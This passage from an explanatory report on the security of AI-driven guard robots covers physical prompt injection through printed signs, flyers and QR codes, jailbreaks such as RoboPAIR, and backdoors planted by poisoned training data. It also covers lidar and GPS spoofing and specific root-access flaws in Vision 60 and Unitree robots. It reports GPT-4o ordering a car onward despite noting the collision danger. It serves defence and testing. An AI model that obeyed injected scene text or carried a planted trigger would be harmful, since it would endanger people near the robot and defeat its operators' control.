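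The best measurements come from *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for command hijacking against embodied AI. The attacker can place a printed sign in the robot's view but cannot touch the robot or its software. The attacker also knows the robot's task and standing instructions, and can try out signs beforehand on the same model the robot uses. A program lists candidate wordings, then searches for the best combination of words and appearance. It tests each combination on many pictures of the scene so that the sign does not depend on one exact view.

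In the physical test, another vehicle blocked a small robot car's way, and the correct response was to stop. The team photographed the scene through the car's camera in different light and positions. The table shows how often the model told the car to drive on.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL, an open model | 17% | 54% | 42% |

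GPT-4o mentioned the danger of a collision in its written reasoning and then gave the order anyway. It was probably easier to attack because it reads text better than InternVL. Both models are well behind the current ones, and the study does not show how a 2026 model would do. Without any sign, InternVL would still have driven into the obstacle 17 percent of the time, which is a poor result with nobody attacking it.

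The wording of the sign mattered more than its look. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26 percent of the time, and optimising the colours and placement as well raised this to 73 percent. Optimising the look of poorly chosen words gave 6 percent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a guard who passes one may not understand it.

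Another simulated task, closer to guard work, required the model to find a police car. Lettering on an ordinary car caused the model to mistake it for a police car. Attacks on this task succeeded up to 95.5 percent of the time, although the lettering contained no commands. A printed vest could similarly fool a guard robot that relies on such a model to tell contractors from strangers, as it sometimes fools people.

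An attacker may need less preparation. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that place text on objects and require neither access to the model nor knowledge of what its user has asked. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), Alvaro Cardenas, who worked on the *CHAI* study, says he expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots. If he is right, guard robots will be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

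### Two demonstrations from 2026

Security companies and researchers have since shown similar attacks on walking robots, but measured the results less. At the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, the security company VicOne demonstrated one on a robot dog running a vision-language-action model that VicOne had trained itself, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report of 12 June. The dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart shape when it saw one of a smiling woman. A researcher then covered the woman's picture with a conference flyer on which some words about combat were enlarged and in bold, and the dog threw a punch.

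VicOne did not report a success rate or any trial with a flyer of harmless text. The flyer also covered part of the picture that was supposed to produce the heart. The words may well have caused the punch, but hiding the woman's face might also have caused it, in a model that had apparently learned two responses. Repeat trials should include a blank sheet and a neutral text of the same size.

The BT6 team presented "kinetic prompt injection" at the Black Hat USA conference in August. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the team used a Unitree Go2 controlled through Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, versions 1.6 and 2.0. The attackers used only the robot's own camera and microphone. Speech near the robot made it behave more aggressively, and a QR code containing an instruction sent it towards a person.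 BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the signal, which is better practice than a single stage demonstration. The report doesn't give success rates either.

BT6 distinguishes several ways this can go wrong. The robot may make one movement that contradicts its task, or it may treat the attacker's words as if they came from the operator. It may also ignore or delay the operator's later commands because of something it encountered earlier. For a guard robot, delayed commands are the worst case, since the control room would discover the problem only when it needed the robot.

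An intruder may only need to make the robot stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) played short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into the robots' audio channel. The robots halted, as they should for a real warning, so the attacker did not have to make the model break any of its rules.

Older attacks use the conversation itself. RoboPAIR, from 2024, is a program that repeatedly rewrites a request until the model stops refusing it. Robey, in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, lists its targets as a self-driving system, a wheeled research robot and the Go2. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* puts the success rate near 100 percent. The attacker must be able to talk to the robot as its user, as a dishonest operator or a thief with the tablet could. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk on Unitree's humanoid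 robots, a single spoken or typed sentence to the onboard language agent was the first step to root access (full control of the computer). The agent evidently had far more access rights than it needed for conversation.

### Limiting what words can do

The obvious remedy is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, to ignore text in the scene. Steinberg and Gal tested seven such defences on four models and found a trade-off. A robot that ignores overheard warnings will presumably also ignore a genuine shout from a colleague in danger.

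Software can enforce a firmer separation between what the camera sees and the orders the robot follows. One model processes the image and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of object, its position and a confidence score. A second program plans the patrol from the form and never receives words from the scene. Orders come through another channel and carry the operator's signature. A sign can still cause a false entry in the form, but it can't add an order.

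Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication or the removal of text can work in general. A car in a public street has to respond to a stranger who waves it round an accident, and nobody can list all such strangers in advance. They accept that authentication works in a closed setting, and a guarded building is much closer to that than a street is. Few people may give the robot orders, and the operator knows their names. Blanking out all text would limit a patrol robot more, because it may need to read door numbers and warning labels.

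The operator can also limit the robot to a fixed list of actions, such as continue, stop, return to the dock, and call a guard. Injection remains as likely, but a successful sign can trigger only these actions, so an instruction to chase someone has no effect. Because a sign could still stop the robot at the wrong moment, the control room should treat an unexplained halt as an alarm. The model should be able to raise an alarm but not cancel one, so that an injected "all clear" changes nothing.

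Movement needs a check that does not pass through any language model. VicOne describes a 2024 study, BadRobot, in which some robots refused a dangerous request in words while the motion software carried it out. A separate controller with its own distance sensors can cut the motors whenever something comes too close. The distance it needs is the distance travelled during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

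d = v × t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot needs about 0.9 metres to stop from a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, and nearly 2.9 metres from 3 metres per second. In the *CHAI* car test, a controller that braked when an obstacle was within stopping distance would have stopped the car whatever was written on the sign. The model must also be unable to disable this controller. BT6 found a command in the Go2's software that turns obstacle avoidance off. ARGUS already has ultrasonic sensors and an Arduino that could run such a controller, though Timofte and colleagues do not describe this use.

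These defences are quick to test because most of them either work or fail. A tester can show the robot a printed request for a harmless action that is not on the list, then one for an action that is. The first request should fail every time. For the second, the tester needs to measure how often the request succeeds and compare that with how often the robot takes the same action without a sign.

### Poisoned training data

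An attacker who can influence a model's training data can plant a weakness instead of having to find one. In data poisoning, the attacker adds a small number of doctored examples so that the model learns a hidden rule. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, which can be a word, a sticker or an object.

VicOne summarises a 2025 study, GoBA, whose researchers report that an ordinary object such as a coffee mug triggered a planted behaviour in a vision-language-action model 97 percent of the time. The model did its usual tasks as well as before. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested planted behaviours on a physical robot that picks up and places objects. They trained a small open model with three proportions of poisoned data and found that a few samples were enough to plant a word that disables the robot. They also point out that open-source robotics relies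 on trust in community contributions.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss a planted trigger because the test images do not contain it. The 450 weapon samples in the ARGUS tests would give the same 89.3 percent even if the model ignored every knife with a yellow sticker on the handle. The tester also cannot try every possible trigger. Checking the data is more promising. If one percent of the roughly 12,500 images behind ARGUS's detector (125 images) were doctored in a way that a careful reviewer would recognise, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. If only 12 were doctored, the chance would fall to about 25 percent, and the reviewer would have to look at most of the collection.

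Records of where the training images came from help with the remaining cases. They should show the operator who supplied and who labelled each image, and a second person should check the labels. If a supplier comes under suspicion, the team can retrain without that supplier's images and compare the two models on the same video. Many teams start from a model that somebody else trained, as ARGUS did with YOLOv8. They can at least download it from the maker and compare its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the maker's. This catches a file swapped on the way, but not a model that was poisoned through the maker's own training data.

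## Measuring the effect of poor light, blocked sensors and false position signals

An intruder doesn't need a printed pattern or a poisoned model if the camera can't capture a usable picture. Guard robots do much of their work at night, so testers must measure how quickly recognition fails as the light fades. The 7 to 10 percent loss of accuracy reported for ARGUS is little help because no light level was given.

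### Why darkness hurts recognition

Light arrives as separate particles, called photons, and each pixel of a camera counts the ones that land on it during the exposure. They arrive at random, so a pixel that should receive 100 may get 93 in one picture and 108 in the next. For N photons, this variation (shot noise) is typically √N. The electronics add a roughly constant error of their own, the read noise r. Independent errors add as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

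SNR = N/√(N + r²)

| Photons captured by a pixel | SNR with a read noise of 3 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000/√10,009 ≈ 100 |
| 100 | 100/√109 ≈ 9.6 |
| 10 | 10/√19 ≈ 2.3 |

A pixel's value is typically off by 1 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and by more than 40 percent at a ratio of 2.3. The larger error hides the slight differences in shade that show the shape of a nose or cheek. Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help, because it multiplies signal and noise equally.

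A longer exposure collects more photons, but it blurs people who are moving. At a walking pace of 1 metre per second, a face moves 3.3 centimetres in 1/30 second. With the camera from the earlier examples, that smears a face at two metres across nearly a quarter of its width, or about 23 pixels. An exposure of 1/300 second cuts the smear to about 2 pixels, but a pixel that would have captured 100 photons now captures 10. Software can align ten short exposures and add them up, but each exposure adds read noise. The combined signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 100/√(100 + 10 × 9) ≈ 7.3, compared with 9.6 for a single 1/30-second exposure. Aligning ten noisy pictures of someone walking is also difficult.

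The same noise hides people from object detectors. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) digitally darkened photographs of 500 brightly lit people, reproducing the noise of the real sensor. The detector's average precision fell from 30 percent at 1,000 captured photons per pixel to 10 percent or less at 10. Below 3.5 photons per pixel, it found none of the people. With a read noise of 3, the signal at that level is about equal to the noise.

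On the real photographs in the same collection, the detector's score stayed roughly constant over the whole range of light. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people were in the range below 100 photons, so the detector may have seemed less affected by darkness than it was. A vendor could truthfully say it had tested a detector at night even if nearly everyone in the test stood under a street lamp.

### Measuring the light

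A light meter measures the light falling on a surface in lux. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) reports readings of 36 to 131 lux in five normally lit rooms, including a corridor, with the meter held upright, as a face would be. In *E-VLA* (2026), a study of robots working in the dark, most pixels in the robot's pictures were nearly black below 75 lux, and objects were barely visible. A normal corridor could therefore be too dark for some robots. How dark a picture is at a given lux depends on the lens, the sensor and the exposure, so the tester should record the average pixel value of the face along with the lux.

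Lux can be misleading outdoors because it counts only light that people can see. Many camera sensors also detect near-infrared light, and moonlight and starlight contain a good deal of it. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) reproduced the full spectrum of five standard night levels over scale models of a town, a forest and other landscapes. They then measured the correlation between each dark picture and a well-lit one of the same scene, where 1 means that the two agree perfectly apart from overall brightness and contrast.

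| Night | Light on the ground | Correlation with the well-lit picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full moon, clear sky | 1 to 0.04 lux | 0.99 |
| Crescent moon, clear sky | 0.01 to 0.002 lux | 0.88 |
| No moon, clear sky | 0.002 to 0.0007 lux | 0.51 |
| No moon, cloud | 0.0007 to 0.0001 lux | 0.23 |

All the team members work for a maker of low-light cameras, and the figures probably come from a night-vision sensor, so an ordinary camera would stop picking up the scene much sooner as the light fades.

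### What infrared and thermal cameras recover

Near-infrared light lies just beyond red, and a small lamp on the robot can supply it without anyone noticing. The grey image shows the face well, but the robot can no longer check the colour of a uniform. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat that bodies give off. It is good at detecting people in complete darkness, but it loses the fine texture of the face and anything printed on a badge, and ordinary window glass blocks the heat it records.

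Either camera creates a mismatch if the register holds colour photographs. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, measured the effect on a small recognition network trained only on colour photographs and on a version adapted to other cameras. Abaare, Ianetta and colleagues (2026), in *VTF900*, ran a much larger thermal test on 900 people sitting about two metres from the camera. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that the software accepted when it also accepted 1 percent of false pairs.

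| Picture compared with a colour photograph | Software | Genuine pairs accepted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared | Trained on colour only | 99.8 to 100% | Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues |
| Thermal | Trained on colour only | 30 to 34% | Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues |
| Thermal | Adapted | 82 to 98% | Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues |
| Thermal, facing the camera | Best of seven systems | 51% | Abaare and colleagues |
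| Thermal, head turned | Best of seven systems | 36% | Abaare and colleagues |

The 51 percent is probably the better guide to performance at a real site. The adapted network scored 98 percent on 35 people after training on others from the same collection, while Abaare and colleagues tested systems trained on pictures from a different collection. A false accept rate of 1 percent is also far too high for controlling a door. Against a register of 200 people, a stranger would match somebody about 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A guard robot should use its thermal camera to find people and another method to identify them.

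Near-infrared is much more promising, at least for learned networks. Timofte and colleagues give no separate result for matching infrared faces with colour photographs like those in the ARGUS register, and a system that compares landmark positions may perform differently from a learned network. Photographing employees with the robot's own infrared camera at enrolment would avoid the need to match infrared with colour. It would also help with ordinary pictures, since *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) found that software scores two photographs of the same person higher when their brightness is similar.

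### Recognition at night and at a distance

Few product figures exist for face recognition in the dark. In *Why sometimes a person's face can't be accurately recognized* (2025), eufy puts the accuracy of its video doorbell's face recognition at 90 percent in good light and 70 percent at night, so the errors triple. It doesn't say how it measured this. Visitors stand close to a doorbell and face it, which people on a patrol route seldom do. The review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) illustrates the effect of picture quality. The best systems exceed 99 percent on some standard collections, but rank the right person first only about 73 percent of the time when they compare surveillance footage with still photographs.

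Infrared lamps solve the problem of poor light for face recognition, but not the problem of distance. Karman, Indrabayu and Kusuma, in *Operational Limits of Near-Infrared Face Recognition*, filmed ten people with an infrared camera and also used infrared pictures for the register of known faces.

| Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 and 8 m | 93% |
| 12 m | 92% |
| 16 m | 68% |
| 20 m | 55% |

These figures are too high for two reasons. The team split the video frames at random between training and testing, so the software was tested on frames nearly identical to those it had learned from. The team also excluded the 24 percent of pictures in which the software had not found the face properly. If those count as failures, the overall accuracy falls from 80 percent to about 61 percent. The drop beyond 12 metres is probably real, though the exact distance depends on the lens.

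### A test that allows "cannot tell"

A useful test varies light, distance and speed separately. Five light levels on the face (300, 100, 30, 10 and 1 lux), three distances (2, 5 and 10 metres) and two speeds (standing and walking) make 30 combinations. If 20 enrolled people and 20 strangers each pass once per combination, the test has 1,200 passes and takes 20 hours at one minute per pass. The tester should save the raw video so that new thresholds or models can be tested on the recordings.

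Twenty strangers per combination are too few to measure a false accept rate, because even if the system admits none of them, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. The first round shows only where recognition breaks down. The longer series of trials should test the combinations just before that point, where the system still produces results but some are wrong.

The system should also be able to report "cannot tell", because a matcher that must choose between "employee" and "stranger" will give an answer even when the picture contains almost no information. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) describes software that checks whether a face in surveillance video is good enough to compare before the comparison is made. In a test with about 600 people, this check made the comparison more reliable. The example below uses invented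 numbers for 100 employees and 100 strangers at 10 lux and five metres.

| Result | Forced to answer | "Cannot tell" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees accepted | 70 | 58 |
| Employees refused | 30 | 4 |
| Strangers accepted | 6 | 1 |
| Strangers refused | 94 | 61 |
| No answer | 0 | 38 of each group |

The second system makes far fewer mistakes but gives no answer in 38 percent of cases. The test report has to state this beside the error rates, because otherwise a vendor can improve its figures by refusing difficult pictures. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, who also tested general vision-language models on pairs of faces, report separately how often each model returned a usable score. The lowest rate was 89 percent.

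The robot should not treat "cannot tell" as "nothing to report", because an intruder could then get past it by spoiling the picture. At a door, it should keep the door shut and ask for a badge. On patrol, it should turn on a lamp, look again, and send the picture to the control room if it still cannot tell.

### How an intruder can use the light

Anyone can find the dark spots on a route by walking it once, and an intruder can make one by removing a bulb, which leaves no trace in the robot's software. At a door, darkness mostly causes the system to refuse employees, which is a nuisance but safe. When a person or weapon detector fails in the dark, it raises no alarm, so the failure goes unnoticed.

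A bright light can hide someone as well as darkness can. The review *Event-based Solutions for Human-centered Applications* (2025) puts the brightness range of a good ordinary camera at about 60 decibels, or 1,000 to 1. If a torch beside a face is 100,000 times as bright as the face, no single exposure can capture both. The camera either shortens the exposure until the face disappears into the noise, or lets the glare spread over the picture. A parked car with its headlights on has the same effect without looking suspicious. The test should therefore include a lamp behind and beside the person, as well as low light.

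Attack detection is another weak point at night, since the detectors that Howard and colleagues tested typically refused more genuine users in near darkness. Staff who are kept waiting outside will ask for a more lenient night setting, which gives an attacker with a photograph a better chance after sunset. *ARGUS* allows repeated tries, which increases that chance further. It is safer to keep the same threshold day and night, limit the number of attempts, and send people whom the camera can't recognise to a badge reader.

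### Lamps, sensors, enhancement and retraining

A lamp is usually the best remedy for poor light because it supplies the missing photons, whereas image enhancement has to guess what they would have shown. Its range is limited, since the light reaching a person falls with the square of the distance. A lamp on the robot that produces 10,000 photons per pixel at one metre produces 100 at ten metres and about 11 at thirty. Fixed lamps at doors and gates avoid this problem and cost little. A visible lamp on a moving robot also reveals its position to intruders, so an infrared lamp makes more sense for patrols.

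A better sensor helps within limits. A pixel twice as wide, behind an equally bright lens, collects four times the light, which in the darkest case above raises the ratio from 2.3 to 5.7. Event cameras are a more radical alternative, in which each pixel reports only changes in brightness. They cover a range of about 140 decibels, or 10,000,000 to 1, so a torch interferes with them much less, but a person who stands still in front of a stationary robot produces almost no signal. In *EventFace* (2026), a study of face recognition with such a camera, people nodded or shook their heads 30 to 50 centimetres from the lens, in conditions very different from a patrol, and only 11 of them took part in the poor-light test.

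Image enhancement software, which brightens dark pictures, clearly helps detectors find faces. *LightenDiffusion* (2024) raised a face detector's average precision on night-time street pictures from 20.2 to 36.4 percent. *TSCnet* (2025) reached 39.4 percent on the same collection with a different detector. Both scores are still poor. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that some methods over-brighten or distort faces, and that scores drop sharply when the detector has to mark the face's position precisely.

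Identification is riskier, because an enhancer can invent detail. *PASDiff* (2026) compares eleven methods on artificially darkened and blurred portraits. After enhancement, a standard recognition network matched between 50 and 71 percent of the faces to the originals. The test was easy in one respect, since each dark picture was made from the photograph it had to match. The test also included no strangers. Enhancement may make two different people look more alike if it fills in missing detail with features typical of faces in general, but the test did not measure this. An operator could reasonably use enhancement to find a face and then show the guard the original picture.

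Retraining on dark pictures takes more effort but adds no invented detail to the image. Pais and colleagues used their darkening method only for testing, but it could also supply training pictures with correct labels, which are hard to add by hand to real night scenes. Retraining cannot recover a face from 3 photons per pixel, though. For a robot like ARGUS, the sensible order is probably to install lamps at the doors, put an infrared lamp on the robot, enrol people with the same infrared camera, and retrain only if the test still shows a gap.

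### Covered, tipped and trapped robots

People have attacked guard robots with cruder methods. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes several incidents. In Silicon Valley, a man beat a security robot to the ground. In San Francisco, a group covered one in barbecue sauce and wrapped it in a tarpaulin. The woman with the bolt cutters in California also tried to push a robot over.

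Colledanchise considers such attacks easy to detect because the robot can't continue its work, but this is true only if something reports that it has stopped. ARGUS's existing sensors would detect most of these attacks. Under a tarpaulin, the lidar measures a few centimetres in every direction and the camera picture goes dark. If the robot is on its side, its inertial sensors measure a tilt of about 90 degrees, and a trapped robot turns its wheels without moving relative to its surroundings. Sauce on the lens is harder to detect because it looks like fog or dirt, but it stays in the same place in the picture while the robot turns. An alarm for each of these cases would be easy to test with a sheet, a wheelbarrow and a stopwatch.

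An attack on the robot may be a decoy for a break-in elsewhere, so the control room should check the fixed cameras along the rest of the route before sending everyone to the robot.

Steering a robot attracts less attention than beating it. In one of Colledanchise's scenarios, criminals repeatedly block a delivery robot's path with cardboard boxes, and it reroutes until it reaches an alley where they can steal it. Neither a virus scanner nor a camera test would reveal the attack, because the sensors work correctly and nobody touches the software. An intruder could use the same method to keep a patrol robot out of a corridor overnight.

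### False lidar signals

Many robots estimate their position by aligning each lidar scan with earlier scans or a stored map, a step called scan matching. An attacker's laser can imitate the returning pulses and make a nonexistent wall appear in the scan. Scan matching then uses the false wall in the alignment, and the robot's position estimate drifts.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tried lidar spoofing outdoors on a moving ground vehicle, using a laser device beside its route. The position error exceeded 4.2 metres with all three localisation programs tested. An error that large could put a patrol robot on the wrong side of a fence on its own map. The vehicle located itself by lidar alone, without inertial sensors or satellite positioning, which made it an easier target than most guard robots.

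Open ground is the most vulnerable. Between buildings, the robot has useful shapes all around it, and one device can overwrite only about 80 degrees of its view, so the rest still gives the right position. In a car park with one building at one end, nearly all the useful points lie in one direction. The team turned this into a score that ranks places by risk. They describe how an attacker would use the score, but an operator can also use it to find the riskiest parts of a patrol route and put a few solid objects there, such as concrete planters.

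In their later paper, *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame much of the protection that buildings gave by making the false wall move, so that errors build up from scan to scan. In simulation, the estimated position was wrong by at least three metres in 87 percent of trials with a moving wall and 23 percent with a stationary one. They then tested the attack in a room full of distinctive shapes, on a rig with a lidar and inertial sensors, similar to a small mobile robot. It succeeded nearly every time against three localisation programs, one of which used the lidar alone.

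The "nearly every time" result comes from running each program 100 times on recorded data, with different random starting values. The programs fail reliably on those recordings, but the runs don't measure how often someone could set up the attack successfully in a new building. The attacker also needs to know the route and the lidar's exact scan pattern. Newer lidars that randomize their pulse timing resist the attack, and a buyer can ask for one.

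### Cross-checking the position

The defence in the same study uses sensors that most robots already carry. Inertial sensors measure turning and acceleration, and odometry measures movement from wheel rotation. Neither depends on laser light from outside. The software compares the direction and speed they give with those from scan matching. If the two disagree by more than a threshold, the robot ignores the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning, adding up its own movements from the last trusted point. After the attack, it restarts scan matching.

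In simulation, 96 percent of the detector's alarms were correct, and it caught 97 percent of the attacks. The 96 percent figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half the moments tested were under attack, the detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the others. A robot that checked once a second would then raise about 145 false alarms an hour on an ordinary night. Requiring the disagreement to last for several seconds would remove many of these but allow a little more drift. The operator should measure false alarms over a week of normal patrols before relying on the check.

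GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the ordinary civilian signal is public, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. A robot can easily detect a sudden false jump of 50 metres by comparing its GPS position with an estimate from its wheels, but a gradual shift is harder to detect. If the wheel estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance travelled, the software has to tolerate a difference of 2 metres after 100 metres and 20 metres after a kilometre. A false signal that shifts the position by 1 metre in every 100 stays within that limit, yet the robot is 10 metres off after a kilometre. Checking against fixed landmarks solves this. A robot that checks its position against a known gatepost every 100 metres, to within 10 centimetres, can detect the first metre of error.

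Testers should not broadcast false satellite signals, because this is illegal in most countries and could affect others nearby. They can instead feed altered positions and lidar scans into a test copy of the software, as in the simulations.

### Alarms for a robot off its route or silent

Colledanchise proposes a simple monitor to detect an attacker steering the robot. It starts a timer each time the robot receives a destination and raises an alarm if the robot does not arrive in time. If the robot has to travel 60 metres at 1 metre per second, a 90-second limit would leave 30 seconds for delays such as a passing trolley. A second rule can raise an alarm when the robot strays more than a few metres from its planned route. ARGUS randomises its routes, so the control room needs a copy of each one before the patrol starts. A detour around boxes should prompt a camera check, even if the robot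 arrives on time.

The monitor has to run in the control room, because a stolen robot with its battery removed can't report anything. The robot can send a short signed message every five seconds, and the control room can raise the alarm after three are missing. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers about 22 metres in those 15 seconds, so a guard knows roughly where to look. The message should include the robot's position, its tilt and the time of its latest camera picture, since a robot covered by a tarpaulin may still send messages on schedule.

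Dead spots in the Wi-Fi will set off the same alarm. Staff can map them during the first weeks and either add an access point or allow a longer gap in contact there, though a thief who knows about a one-minute gap could use it to steal the robot. Silence may also mean that someone is interfering with the radio link or has taken it over. In either case, the first response is to check the nearest fixed camera and send somebody.

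## Finding and closing software and radio weaknesses

When a patrol robot stops communicating, an attacker may have taken it over, and researchers have shown how this could happen on several commercial models. Most of the published work concerns Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which armed forces and data centres use, and Unitree's much cheaper robot dogs and humanoids, which some police forces have begun to try.

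The scores below come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can reach it remotely, needs no login and gains full control.

### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three flaws in version 0.27.2 of the robot's software. The most serious, rated 9.2, is that the link between the operator's tablet and the robot has no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record genuine traffic and then send commands from another computer as if it were the tablet. The link's protocol is based on MAVLink, so much of its format is already publicly documented. The link runs over 4G as well as Wi-Fi, so the attacker might not have to be nearby.

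Another flaw is that the robot's internal router gives an address to any device plugged into the robot's sockets. An attacker could plug in a small wireless access point while the robot is charging and then read all the robot's data from a distance, because its modules exchange ROS 2 messages without authentication. The remaining flaw is in the controller app, which contains the credentials for the robot's Wi-Fi and for remote login. The app stores them encrypted but presumably has to decrypt them to use them, so a patient attacker with a copy of the app could recover them and take full control of the robot.

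INCIBE appears to have swapped the ratings of the socket flaw and the credentials flaw. It rates the socket flaw 8.7 as an attack from the local network and files it under hard-coded credentials. It rates the credentials flaw 7.0 as an attack that needs physical access and files it under faulty authentication. Each rating and category fits the other flaw's description much better. An operator who fixes flaws in order of score would lock the sockets first, although the credentials in the app are probably more urgent.

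INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports three more flaws, all in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can open its administration page without a login (8.7), watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. Someone with a modified app can join the real operator's live session unnoticed (7.7), see the video and send some commands. An attacker on the local network can also intercept the connection between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator and block attempts to reconnect (8.7). A site that uses this robot therefore needs a way to stop it without the app, such as a physical button.

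An attacker may also be able to combine the flaws from the two years. If the Wi-Fi credentials in the older app still work on a robot, anyone who has recovered them can join its internal network, where the administration page requires no login. Changing the robot's Wi-Fi password is a quick precaution.

Ghost Robotics has apparently not fixed the three July flaws. vuln.today's *Vision 60* marks all three with "patch" and describes a vendor patch for one of them as available, but this is probably a labelling error. In the official CVE record for the administration page flaw, INCIBE states that no solution is known but tags its link to the advisory as "patch". A database that reads such tags automatically would show a patch even though the advisory names none. Modern Robotics & A.I. also listed no fix as of 4 December 2026, and INCIBE's 2025 advisory names none for the older flaws. An operator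 should rely on a patch only once Ghost Robotics has given a version number and a test on the robot has confirmed the fix.

The scores probably understate the risk for a guard robot. CVSS separates harm to the flawed device from harm to other systems, and INCIBE entered no effect on other systems for any of the six flaws. That makes sense for a robot on its own, but not for one that can open a gate or call a lift. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the company helped develop a separate scoring system for robots in 2018 because CVSS leaves out physical safety and the robot's surroundings.

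### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots receive the Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth during set-up. Every robot used the same encryption key for these messages, and Makris had already published it. The robots also passed the network details, without checking them, to software with root access, so anyone in Bluetooth range could insert a command and take full control. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) scores the flaw 7.3 on an older version of the scale.

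Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris says they ignored his attempts to warn them. Hackaday's *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (May 2026) reported that Benn Jordan found he could run commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password field. His robot may have had old software, but a fix doesn't protect a robot until someone installs it.

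The G1 also sends data to its maker. The security company Alias Robotics, working with Makris and Finisterre, recorded these transmissions for ten minutes in September 2025 and described them in *Cybersecurity AI*. Every 300 seconds, without notifying the operator, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes on its battery, joints, software services and computing load. Alias Robotics also saw microphone, camera and lidar data moving inside the robot but could not confirm that any of it left the robot.

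The published figures for how much data the robot sends differ widely. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes adds up to about 1.3 megabytes a day, but the data rates of the two server connections imply 15 gigabytes a day, more than 10,000 times as much. Either the rates were short peaks or most of the traffic was something other than these reports. A week of firewall logs would be enough to measure how much data leaves the robot, though encryption would hide the content. The risk of eavesdropping on site is clearer, because the robot's modules exchange audio, video and lidar data without encryption, so someone on the same local network could record them.

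Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found a flaw in the Go2 in October 2025, two days after their robot arrived. The flaw is in DDS (Data Distribution Service), the messaging standard that ROS 2 normally runs on. GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) reports that the robot accepts messages from any computer on its network, even if they contain a program. The robot stores the program and links it to a button on the handheld controller. When somebody presses the button, the program runs with root access, and the link remains after a restart. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5, or 8.0 on the older scale.

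*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that the attack then failed on version 1.1.11 because Unitree had closed off the message channel on the standard model. The weak code was still there, and the same day Laflamme and Peng reached it by altering data stored in the Go2's phone app. On 24 February 2026, 113 days after they submitted their evidence, Unitree released version 1.1.13 to fix the app route. Laflamme expects the message flaw to remain in the EDU version, which gives customers more freedom to run their own programs. A company adding its own guard software to a Go2 would probably choose that version.

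In August 2026 Laflamme published UniBLEed, two routes to root access on the Unitree G1 EDU robot. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian news report, says that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives the route over the local network a severity score of 8.7. That route combines an interface that requires no login, a key that any program on the robot can read, and poor checks on uploaded files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) gives the route that starts with Bluetooth a score of 7.7.

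In the Bluetooth route, the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it, but Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the service did so for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used the key to make the robot join his Wi-Fi network, then gained root access through a memory error in the Bluetooth software. A hacked G1 could attack the next one in range in the same way. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far the attack would spread across a site.

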